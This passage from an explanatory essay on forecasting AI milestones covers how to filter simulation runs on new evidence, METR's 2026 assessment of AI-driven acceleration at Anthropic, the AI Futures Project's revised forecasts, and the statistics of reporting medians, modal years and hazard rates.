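The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one run has all the weight, to the number of runs, when all the weights are equal. In the invented example it is about 7,650 out of 10,000. The tolerance filter gives each run a weight of 1 or 0, so its effective sample size is the number of runs it keeps, which is 720.

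Both methods put the median in October 2032. Chance variation in the simulation typically moves the median by about five weeks with 720 runs, and by less than two weeks with the weights. Neither error matters much, because the middle 80% of the surviving runs arrive over more than five years. With seven effective runs, the error would matter, because it is typically about a year.

### Climate projections constrained by observed warming

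For decades, climate scientists have used past observations to correct their models' projections, and one of the resulting forecasts has since been tested. In 1999 Myles Allen and colleagues at Oxford compared simulated warming with temperatures observed up to 1996. They then scaled the simulated future warming by the same factors that made the simulated past match the observations, a method closely related to weighting runs. They forecast that the decade to 2012 would be about a quarter of a degree Celsius warmer than the decade to 1996. Allen and two colleagues checked the forecast in 2013 and found it was right to within a few hundredths of a degree.

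A more recent case is closer to filtering. Several climate models built for the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected much more warming than the previous generation had. Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues found in 2020 that the models that projected the most future warming also tended to overestimate warming in recent decades. Using the observed trend as a constraint lowered the median warming projected in a high-emissions scenario by more than 16% for 2050 and more than 14% for 2090. In a scenario with ambitious emissions cuts, the reductions were 14% and 8%. The IPCC then used observed warming to constrain its own temperature projections for the first time.

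Climate scientists have two advantages over someone forecasting an AI milestone. They observe the same quantity they want to forecast, global temperature, and they can run a model for centuries with greenhouse gases held constant to see how much temperatures vary by chance. The forecaster in the invented example had to guess that scatter. But many climate models share code and assumptions, so counting the models that match the new data overstates the evidence. Allen's success is also only one test, of a quantity that changes slowly.

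### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The AI Futures Project filtered its simulations using data from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its AI systems. According to the newsletter thezvi, the internal data METR could examine included benchmark scores for unreleased systems, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents.

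The main public measurement is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) puts this growth at about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. METR calculated a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this 1.9-fold acceleration.

The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed parts of its analysis, such as how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was only 1.4 when systems from all developers were included. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its systems are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast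 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement about this within METR's team.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps ≈80%", and thought other causes had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Some of the support comes from informal polls and interviews of Anthropic's staff. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal system rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI.

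A 12-fold productivity gain may be consistent with a doubled pace of progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI systems improve through more training compute and better software. If each accounted for half of past progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If that matters about as much as their labour, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find as research goes faster, she arrives at a labour speed-up of about ten times.

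Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain, and self-reported productivity has been wrong before, so the agreement between the ten and the staff's 12 is weak confirmation. Her calculation still shows why a filter has to use the right variable. A forecaster who compared the staff's 12 with the simulated pace of overall progress would keep simulation runs that have little in common with Anthropic's situation.

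The attribution to AI is also open to challenge. In a comment on the METR report, nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, pointed out that the rate of improvement in OpenAI's scores had already roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with that acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration came a year or so later and was about the same size, so it may have come from the same change in training methods, adopted later. This would also help explain why the figure for all developers is lower, because OpenAI's acceleration would already be part of the earlier trend.

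METR's own view of late 2025 is compatible with this. But a one-off change in training methods should make the pace faster but steady, whereas METR thought AI's contribution was growing. The public report lacks most of the evidence that could distinguish between the two.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried other trend lines on METR's graph. With a one-off jump when Claude Mythos appeared, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new trend ten weeks after the first Mythos version gave 1.69. These are informal fits to a small number of points, but they suggest that part of the 1.9 could be a jump in level, which needn't continue as faster growth. dprkay's own guess was that the pace was now about double and had been closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

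Readers can't settle these questions with the public evidence. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removal and whether a finding depended on the removed information. METR submitted about 100 pages and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. The public version includes the index's growth but not the estimates of algorithmic progress or most of the support for the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that releasing the details would help competitors go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and notes that critics also question METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic's cooperation.

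### From the assessment to a filtered forecast

The AI Futures Project responded on 10 November. Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's findings implied AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. The main figures in the assessment give about the same result. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, for a total of 1.72.

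That number could have been quite different. The table applies the same calculation to other values of the overall acceleration and of AI's share.

| Overall acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

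To compare the AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 with *AI 2027*, the group adjusted its model until it roughly reproduced the scenario. According to 凤凰网, the adjusted model reached 1.7 in about April 2027, so reality was about five months ahead. That lead applies only to this indicator, and a smaller acceleration would have shortened it by matching an earlier point in the scenario.

For the new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched the METR-based estimate. When they conditioned on a value of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027, only three months later. They also tried several simpler methods.

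| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, conditioned on 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| AI's research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software speed-up gained per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | During 2027 |
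| Labour speed-up reported by staff, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

"Research taste" is the ability to choose promising experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. The straight-line method gives July or September, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The software method gives July if AI made no meaningful contribution twelve months earlier, and December if the staff's reports are accurate. Davidson's model forecasts superintelligence in about a year, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating. SAR would come before that.

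The six methods are not fully independent. The straight-line method is a simplified version of the filtered model, several methods use Anthropic's data, and two depend on staff reports. If the staff overstate how much AI helps them, the mid-2028 date could be too early. The same error could make the software method's December date too late, because overstating AI's help a year ago would make its growth since then look slower than it was. Most of the simple methods also leave out the extra speed that further automation would bring, which would make their dates too late.

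The filtered model gives the earliest forecast partly because it includes further automation. Lifland and colleagues give a second reason: in most of the surviving runs, AI's research taste in September 2026 was already higher than in the straight-line method, so these runs had less improvement left to make. In the median case, it matched the taste of a median human researcher.

### One reading or two

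Many different histories can lead to a speed-up of 1.7 in November, so that value alone doesn't determine how fast the speed-up was growing. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the SAR date moved later, because in the typical run that matched only the November value, the speed-up had been growing faster than it does between those two values.

Suppose one run goes from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, and another goes from 1.05 to 1.7. Both match the November reading equally well. If the part above 1 grows exponentially, it rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in the first run, doubling about every 3.3 months, and from 0.05 to 0.7 in the second, doubling about every 1.6 months. By February 2027, the first run is at 2.3 and the second is at 3.6.

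The May reading rules out runs like the second, which is a good reason to prefer the later forecast over February 2027 if the reading is at all accurate. But each reading needs its own allowance for error. The evidence about growth is the difference between 1.2 and 1.7, so an error of 0.1 in the May value would matter a lot. If the May value were 1.1 instead of 1.2, the part above 1 would have grown sevenfold in six months, doubling every 2.1 months. If both readings rely on the same staff's impressions of AI's usefulness, their errors are likely to be related, and treating them as independent would make the filter too strict about some combinations of errors and too loose about others.

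METR's 1.9 is the growth rate of an index over about a year, but the filter uses AI's contribution to the pace at one moment. If the acceleration built up during the year, its value in November would be higher than the yearly average. Ideally, a filter would avoid converting between the two by computing the index in every run from October 2025 to October 2026, with noise, and comparing its slope with the one METR measured.

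### What METR's range does to the result

The median is February 2027 if AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. That would be the right forecast after METR's report only if METR had measured the speedup without error, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3. Conditioning on 1.7 alone resembles the invented forecaster's mistake of filtering on the true pace.

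Allowing for the range would shift the forecast date as well as widen the forecast. Before the assessment, even Kokotajlo's distribution gave less than 4% to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Under such a prior, runs at 1.4 are far more common than runs at 2. If METR's evidence is nearly as compatible with 1.4 as with 1.7, many more runs near 1.4 would pass a filter that allowed for the error.

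A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the prior for the AI-driven speed-up had a median of 1.25 and followed a bell curve on the log scale, with a 4% chance of a value above 1.7. The median is invented, but thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026. The prior's log standard deviation is then about 0.18. If the error in the measured value of 1.7 has a log standard deviation of 0.25, which roughly covers METR's range, the measurement gets a third of the weight and the revised estimate is about 1.4. If the error's log standard deviation is 0.16, which corresponds to the statistical interval for the index alone, the revised estimate is about 1.5.

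METR's judgement arguably deserves more weight than this. METR drew on internal evidence that it considered more informative than the index, so its real error may be smaller than the public range suggests. The prior also deserves less trust after a result that was so unlikely under it, which bears on whether the model needs rebuilding. In one respect, the range makes earlier dates more likely, because it extends further above 1.7 than below it. Still, someone who accepts both the model's prior and METR's uncertainty should expect a current speed-up below 1.7 and a SAR date later than February 2027.

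All things considered, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR to arrive sometime in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This forecast is less exact than the filtered date, and its range ends ten months after the filtered median. It also agrees with the results of most of the simpler methods, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the filter alone.

### When few runs survive

A probability below 4% means that fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 had a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Even fewer would fall in a narrow band around 1.7, and requiring runs to match the May reading as well would remove more. If each condition keeps one run in ten and the conditions are unrelated, three conditions leave 10 runs out of 10,000. The median of 10 runs can change a lot when the simulation is repeated with new random numbers.

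A shortage of surviving runs is easy to fix. The forecaster can simulate more runs, or sample more heavily from the parameter values where runs survive and use weights to correct for the oversampling. Readers can judge whether she has enough runs if she reports the effective sample size. Adding runs doesn't change the prior, though, and after a surprising measurement the forecast depends much more on the prior's extremes.

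Suppose the invented forecaster had measured a pace of 0.28 instead of 0.65. Her model gave a 3.6% chance of a measurement that low or lower. About 160 of the 10,000 runs have a measured pace between 0.26 and 0.30. With 5.44 units to go, the median date in those runs is early 2037, and there are enough of them to locate it to within about four months. These figures depend partly on the prior's log standard deviation, which she set at 0.5 by judgement and could as easily have set at 0.6.

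| Measured pace | Median date with a prior spread of 0.5 | With a prior spread of 0.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 2032.8 | 2033.1 | 3 months |
| 0.28 | 2037.3 | 2038.5 | 15 months |

The same small change in the prior matters five times as much after the surprising measurement, and simulating a million runs would not reduce the difference. With 45,000 runs she would have 720 surviving runs, as in the ordinary case, and her answer would be precise, but it would still depend mostly on her choice of 0.5.

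A forecaster pays even less attention to the extremes when her model has 33 parameters. She usually thinks about a parameter's middle value and a plausible range, so the chance of a value far outside that range depends on which standard curve she happened to choose. An unusually fast run typically requires several extreme values at once, so the runs that remain after filtering also depend on whether she let the parameters vary independently. If fast coding automation and quick improvement in research taste tend to go together in reality but not in her simulation, she will have too few runs with both.

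She can learn something about this from what the surviving runs have in common. One purpose Lifland and colleagues gave for their filter was to show which parameter settings were plausible in the straight-line method. She can also check the shared features against other evidence. In the typical surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon. Both can be true, because an AI system could have good taste and still be unable to finish a long project. But Anthropic's researchers could judge the taste of their own systems directly. If they put it below that of a median researcher, the runs with weaker taste should get more weight, and in those runs AI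 has further to go before SAR.

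## How the median, the modal year and the probabilities move

In January 2027 the invented forecaster has 4.7 units to go. She expects a long-run pace of 0.81 units a year, with a log standard deviation of 0.35. The time remaining is therefore lognormal, with a median of 5.8 years. She can calculate the chance of arrival in each calendar year as she did in January 2025.

| Calendar year | Forecast of January 2025 | Forecast of January 2027 |
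|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 2027 | 6.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 2028 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 2029 | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| 2030 | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| 2031 | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| 2032 | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| 2033 | 7.4% | 16.5% |
| 2034 | 5.5% | 11.7% |
| 2035 | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| After 2035 | 11.3% | 11.0% |

Her median date moves 22 months, from January 2031 to October 2032. Her modal year moves three years, from 2029 to 2032. Her probability of arrival before January 2030 falls from 36% to 3%. A journalist could truthfully report a delay of less than two years, a delay of three years, or a twelvefold fall in the probability of arrival before 2030.

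### Why the modal year moves further than the median

For a lognormal with median *m* and log standard deviation *s*, the density (the probability per year at time *t*) is

*f*(*t*) = exp(−(ln *t* − ln *m*)² / (2*s*²)) / (*t* *s* √(2π)).

The exponential is largest at the median, but dividing by *t* favours earlier dates. Taking the logarithm of *f* and setting its derivative to zero gives the peak:

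*t* = *m* · exp(−*s*²).

The original forecast peaks at 6 · exp(−0.25), or 4.67 years, which is September 2029, 16 months before the median. The new forecast peaks at 5.83 · exp(−0.125), or 5.14 years from January 2027, which is February 2032, only 8 months before the median. The peak therefore moves 30 months later, 22 because of the slower pace and 8 because of the narrower distribution.

A change in uncertainty can also move the modal year by itself. If she kept her original median of January 2031 but raised the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8, her modal year would move a year earlier, to 2028. Her probability of arrival before January 2030 would rise from 36% to 41%, and her probability of a very late arrival would also rise. Similarly, in December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution. The AI Futures Project reports that he ended with a 9% chance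 of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

The modal year is also sensitive to chance. In the new forecast, 2032 is about one percentage point more probable than 2031. If the forecaster estimated the two probabilities from the 720 simulation runs that passed her filter, random variation would put 2031 ahead about three times in ten, changing her modal year by a full year. The same variation would typically change the median by only about five weeks.

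### Probabilities for early and late dates

The new forecast gives much lower probabilities of arrival by early dates, almost the same by later ones, and slightly higher by the latest. The probability of arrival before January 2033 falls from 72% to 53%, the probability before January 2036 stays at 89%, and the probability before January 2040 rises from 96.7% to 98.8%. The 2040 figure rises because two years of data have made a very slow long-run pace less likely, as well as a very fast one. She should be careful with that result, since she has not yet allowed for changes in the pace after 2027.

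If a revision moves the whole curve later by a short time *d* without changing its shape, the probability of arrival by *t* falls by about *f*(*t*) × *d*. In her original forecast, a delay of one month lowers the probability for January 2030 by 1.2 percentage points but the probability for January 2040 by less than 0.1 points. A forecaster who reports only a probability for a distant date can therefore make a large revision look trivial.

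### When the only news is that nothing has happened

Suppose the forecaster never measures any progress. She publishes her forecast in January 2025, leaves it alone and checks now and then whether the milestone has arrived. Each time it hasn't, she has to rule out the dates that have passed and scale up the rest. Write *F*(*t*) for the original probability of arrival by time *t*. If the milestone has not arrived by *t*, the probability that it arrives by some later time *u* is

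P(*T* ≤ *u* | *T* > *t*) = (*F*(*u*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

The new median *m* is the time at which this equals one half, so

*F*(*m*) = (1 + *F*(*t*)) / 2.

By January 2030 she has ruled out 35.8% of the original distribution. Her new median is therefore July 2032, the date by which she originally gave arrival a 67.9% probability.

Differentiating both sides with respect to *t* gives the speed at which the median moves:

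d*m*/d*t* = *f*(*t*) / (2*f*(*m*)).

The median moves quickly if the original forecast gave a high probability to arrival around now and a low probability to arrival around the current median.

| Date reached without arrival | Probability ruled out | New median | Wait until the median | Speed of the median (months per year) | Modal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 1.4% | January 2031 | 4.1 years | 1.6 | 2029 |
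| January 2029 | 20.9% | November 2031 | 2.8 years | 7.7 | 2029 |
| January 2030 | 35.8% | July 2032 | 2.6 years | 9.5 | 2030 |
| January 2032 | 62.1% | April 2034 | 2.3 years | 11.2 | 2032 |
| January 2035 | 84.7% | April 2037 | 2.2 years | 12.1 | 2035 |

Non-arrival tells her almost nothing at first, but by 2030 her median is moving later by more than nine months a year.

From January 2029 onward, her modal year is always the first year left, because the original density peaks in September 2029 and falls from then on. In January 2030 she gives 2030 a 22% chance. Anyone who followed only her modal year would be told every January that the milestone was most likely to arrive that year. She wouldn't be making a mistake, but her only evidence would be the passage of time. If she had measured progress in January 2027, she would already have known that 2030 had only an 11% chance.

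A forecaster who does measure progress should not also adjust for the two years that have passed without the milestone arriving. The January 2027 forecast already accounts for this because it uses her measurement of 1.3 units out of 6, which implies that the milestone hasn't arrived.

### Rising and falling hazard rates

Statisticians who study survival times use the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet:

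*h*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

The chance of surviving to the new median is half the chance of surviving to today. Putting this into the formula for the median's speed gives

d*m*/d*t* = *h*(*t*) / *h*(*m*).

As long as the event hasn't happened, the median moves later at a speed equal to today's hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median. If the hazard rate is constant, as it is for radioactive decay, the median moves one year later for every year of waiting. If the hazard rate rises over time, the median moves by less than a year for each year of waiting, and the expected wait shrinks. If it falls, the median moves by more than a year, and the expected wait grows.

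The invented forecaster's hazard rate rises from 4% a year in January 2027 to 23% in January 2030. It peaks at about 31% around 2035 and then falls slowly, which is why the wait in the table stops shrinking. The hazard rate of a lognormal always rises and then falls. It rises at first because the milestone is probably still some way off, and each year without it brings it closer. It falls after a long wait because the most likely explanation is then that the pace is much slower than she thought.

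The hazard rate in Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC fell much more steeply. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The average hazard rate is about 7% a year up to mid-2027, 12% over the next five years and 3% after that. If AC had not arrived by mid-2032 and he had learned nothing else, his new median would be his original 75% date. A lognormal curve through his 50% and 90% dates puts that at about 2047, so six and a half years without AC would have moved his median more than 14 years later.

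That belief is reasonable if current methods will produce AC either fairly soon or not at all. But in practice Lifland would learn much more by 2032, and the calculation shows only how much his forecast relies on the next few years.

Some forecasters also assign some probability to the event never happening. Suppose the invented forecaster had set aside 10% for "never" and spread the other 90% over the same lognormal. Her original median would have been June 2031. If the event had not happened by January 2030 and there was no other news, the probability of "never" would have risen to 15% and the median would have moved to March 2033, eight months later than without the 10%. In January 2036, "never" would reach 50%. After that she would have no median date, although she could still report the probability for any given year.

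Kokotajlo's 6% chance of no AGI in 2050 would grow in the same way. If AGI had not arrived by his median date and he had learned nothing else, he would have ruled out half of his distribution, and the 6% would become 12%.

### Could elapsed time explain the later dates on Metaculus?

On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, users predict when a single AI system will pass a set of tests, including a version of the Turing test. The question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. The table shows how the combined forecast changed.

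| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 10 September 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 5 October 2029 |
| 18 July 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | | 17 October 2027 | |
| 20 June 2026 | 11 November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| Later in 2026 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

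Between August 2025 and June 2026 the median moved 14 months later, which might suggest that the forecasters had become more pessimistic. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes such a change among people who follow AI. In its account, reasoning models made very early dates popular in late 2024 and early 2025, but opinion swung so far back in the second half of 2025 that many forecasts were later than before those models existed.

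Elapsed time alone could account for the whole 14 months. A lognormal curve that passes through all three August dates gives a 36% chance of arrival before 20 June 2026. Removing that 36% and scaling the remaining 64% up to 100% gives the dates in the middle column below.

| | August 2025 forecast, updated only for non-arrival | Actual forecast, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% chance by | June 2027 | November 2026 |
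| Median | February 2029 | June 2028 |
| 75% chance by | March 2033 | March 2032 |

All three actual dates are earlier than those in the middle column, so by June the Metaculus forecasters had become slightly more optimistic than their earlier forecast implied. Drawing straight lines between the August dates, instead of a lognormal curve, moves the expected median to May 2029 but does not change this conclusion.

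The formula for the median's speed even accounts for the fast movement in the autumn of 2025. The August forecast gave a 25% chance by 9 January, 131 days away, which averages 0.19% a day if all of that probability lay in the future. Near the median, the density was between 0.031% and 0.038% a day. The median should therefore have moved two and a half to three days later for each day that passed. It moved 181 days later in the 60 days from 31 August to 30 October, or about three days per day.

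Earlier, the forecasters didn't always allow for elapsed time in this way. In December 2024, Metaculus gave a 25% chance of arrival by 10 September 2025, so by the end of August nearly a quarter of the probability in that forecast was on dates that had already passed. Non-arrival alone should have moved the median to between December 2027 and April 2028, but it was still April 2027. Good news about AI could have offset the passage of time, but many forecasters may not have updated their answers. Between the July and August forecasts on Metaculus, the median moved 13 days earlier. If some of the August probability was left over from forecasts that had already failed, part of the later movement came from forecasters making overdue updates.

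In the last row of the table, the median moved more than nine months earlier. Elapsed time can't explain this, because ruling out dates that have passed can only move a median later. Either the forecasters who returned to Metaculus had seen evidence of faster progress, or different people were answering.

Elapsed time also explains little of the movement in Kokotajlo's own forecast. The AI Futures Project lists his median for AGI as 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If he had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving during those nine months, its failure to arrive would move his median to the date by which he had originally given it a 52.5% chance. If he had assigned a probability of about 15% a year around his original median, that date would be about two months later. The other two years or more came from new evidence and a new model.

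### The newspaper reports of January 2026

When the AI Futures Project published its new model at the end of December 2025, several newspapers reported that a prediction of doom in 2027 had slipped. Besides complaining about the mixed statistics and the website's default display, the group objects that *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied it had been confident about 2027. According to AXRP, nearly everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. A most likely year can still be improbable, as 2029 was for the invented forecaster, who gave it 15%. Astral Codex Ten had described the story better on the day it came out, calling it roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

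The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new model's dates. It reported a delay of about three years and a revised prediction of 2034 for superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in late 2027. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that his forecasts were already later than 2027 when the scenario came out. The *Washington Post*, whose headline, according to the AI Futures Project, was "The world has a few more years", compared the old modal year with Kokotajlo's new medians.

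Every row of the next table except the first compares figures of the same kind. Where the group recorded only a year, the differences use the middle of that year as the date.

| Comparison | April 2025 | December 2025 or January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, scenario against new model | Late 2027 | 2034 | About 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
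| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |
| Superhuman coder at median parameters, if time horizons grow exponentially in the old model | September 2028 | December 2031 | 3.25 years |
| Superhuman coder at median parameters, if growth accelerates | January 2027 | December 2031 | 5 years |

The seven-year delay is twice the change in Lifland's median and nearly three times the change in Kokotajlo's. Some of the difference may be real, because superintelligence comes after AGI and the new model has a slower takeoff. But much of it comes from measuring from the modal year instead of the median. This added about four years to the apparent delay for Lifland and about one for Kokotajlo, whose median was already 2028. The three-year delay for coding was roughly right, but only by luck. It exceeds the change in Kokotajlo's AGI date by only about six months, and it is smaller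 than the change in the model itself.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year prominently, so journalists who wanted a fair comparison would have had to search for the numbers. Its December announcement also blurred the distinction in one passage, where the group wrote that the old model "with median parameters" predicted "medians" of 2027 to 2028. The group has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

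### Why median parameters don't give the median date

A model run with every parameter at its median often doesn't return the median date. For example, suppose a project has two stages, and each is independently and equally likely to take 1, 2 or 6 years. The median for each stage is 2 years, so the run at median parameters takes 4 years, but the median for the whole project is 7 years.

There are nine equally likely combinations:

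| | Second stage takes 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage takes 1 year | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 years | 7 | 8 | 12 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. The median of the simulations is 7 years, three years more than the total at median parameters. A long delay in either stage is enough to make the whole project late, and the chance of at least one is five in nine.

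The median can also be lower than the result of the run at median parameters. If the two stages were instead rival methods, and the project finished as soon as either one worked, the run at median parameters would give 2 years. But in five of the nine cases at least one method would take only 1 year, so the median would be 1 year.

A run of the AI Futures Model at median parameters can also fail to show an outcome that occurs in many of the simulations. In the model, AI's improving research taste can speed up AI research at an ever faster rate, even without more computing power or better coding. With Lifland's median parameters this doesn't happen, because each doubling of the speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

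A run at median parameters is still useful for explaining how a model works, because a person can follow it from start to finish. It is also a fair way to compare two versions of a model, if both dates come from such runs. When the AI Futures Project compared the full distributions, the new model's median for a superhuman coder was five years later than the old one's, and its probability of arrival before the old median was only 9%. The invented forecaster's probability of arrival before her old median, January 2031, similarly falls from 50% to 14% after her revision.

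### Reporting a revision

A forecaster can prevent most of these misunderstandings by publishing the old and new forecasts side by side, using the same statistics for the same milestone. It also helps to include the old forecast updated only for non-arrival, which shows how much of the change comes from the passage of time. The invented forecaster's report for January 2027 would look like this.

| | January 2025 forecast | Updated only for non-arrival | January 2027 forecast |
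|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 6 units from the January 2025 level | Same | Same |
| Source | Model output, no adjustment | Same | Same |
| Condition | No deliberate slowdown | Same | Same |
| Median date | 1 January 2031 | 20 January 2031 | October 2032 |
| Modal year | 2029 (15%) | 2029 (15%) | 2032 (20%) |
| Before January 2030 | 36% | 35% | 3% |
| Before January 2033 | 72% | 71% | 53% |
| Before January 2036 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

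The source row should show whether the numbers come from the model or from a person's all-things-considered forecast, and whose parameters the model used. If the forecaster publishes both, each needs its own table. The date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median should have its own row and never replace the median of the forecast.

The condition matters because some forecasts describe what would happen under an assumption that may prove false. The forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. If companies deliberately stopped work for a year, the absence of AC during that year would be very weak evidence of how soon they could have built it at full speed. The forecaster should then not remove that year's probability in the usual way. She should also tell readers when the condition has failed, because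 the dates no longer apply to the actual world.

She should choose the fixed dates when she first publishes the forecast and keep them until they pass. One should be early enough to matter to people who have to prepare for a fast arrival, one near the median, and one well into the tail. If she had reported only January 2036, readers would have seen no revision. They might have thought she had almost ruled out the milestone if she had reported only January 2030.

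## Stating uncertainty about future trends

The invented forecaster's revised forecast allows for error in her estimate of the long-run pace, but it assumes that the pace will stay constant until the milestone arrives. She would learn a good deal about the pace so far from two more years of measurements, but much less about whether researchers will run short of money in 2031 or find a better method.

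After reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. People who expect TED-AI late usually think the step from SAR to TED-AI will be slow because it depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields. If they are right, even a perfect measurement of the current acceleration would not reduce the uncertainty about how long that step will take. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. If so, the fast pace may last only as long as companies can keep adding computing power so quickly.

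### Adding the future to the invented forecast

In January 2027 the forecaster has 4.7 units to go and expects a long-run pace of 0.81 units a year, with a log standard deviation of 0.35. She now multiplies that pace by a factor *F* for the years ahead. *F* has a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.4, so she sees a roughly two-in-three chance that the future pace will be between 0.67 and 1.49 times the long-run pace. The time remaining is *T* = 4.7/(*V* × *F*), and

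ln *T* = ln 4.7 − ln *V* − ln *F*.

If *V* and *F* are independent, their variances on the log scale add to 0.125 + 0.16 = 0.285, so the new log standard deviation is 0.53.

The 0.4 is a judgement, but she can check part of it. She has already assumed that the pace over any two years varies around the long-run pace with a log standard deviation of 0.5. The median wait of 5.8 years contains about 2.9 such periods, and if they are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√2.9, or 0.29. A total of 0.4 then leaves about 0.27 for lasting changes in the trend, because 0.29² + 0.27² is about 0.4².

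| | Pace stays the same | Pace may change |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | October 2032 | October 2032 |
| 90% interval | April 2030 to June 2037 | June 2029 to January 2041 |
| Modal year | 2032 (20%) | 2031 (15%) |
| Before January 2030 | 3% | 11% |
| Before January 2033 | 53% | 52% |
| Before January 2036 | 89% | 79% |
| Before January 2040 | 98.8% | 93.4% |

The median stays the same because the forecaster thinks the pace is as likely to rise as to fall. The most likely year moves earlier only because the distribution is wider.

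More data would narrow this forecast only a little. A second two-year measurement would reduce the log standard deviation from 0.53 to 0.49. Even if the long-run pace were known to be exactly 0.81, the 90% interval would still run from January 2030 to April 2038.

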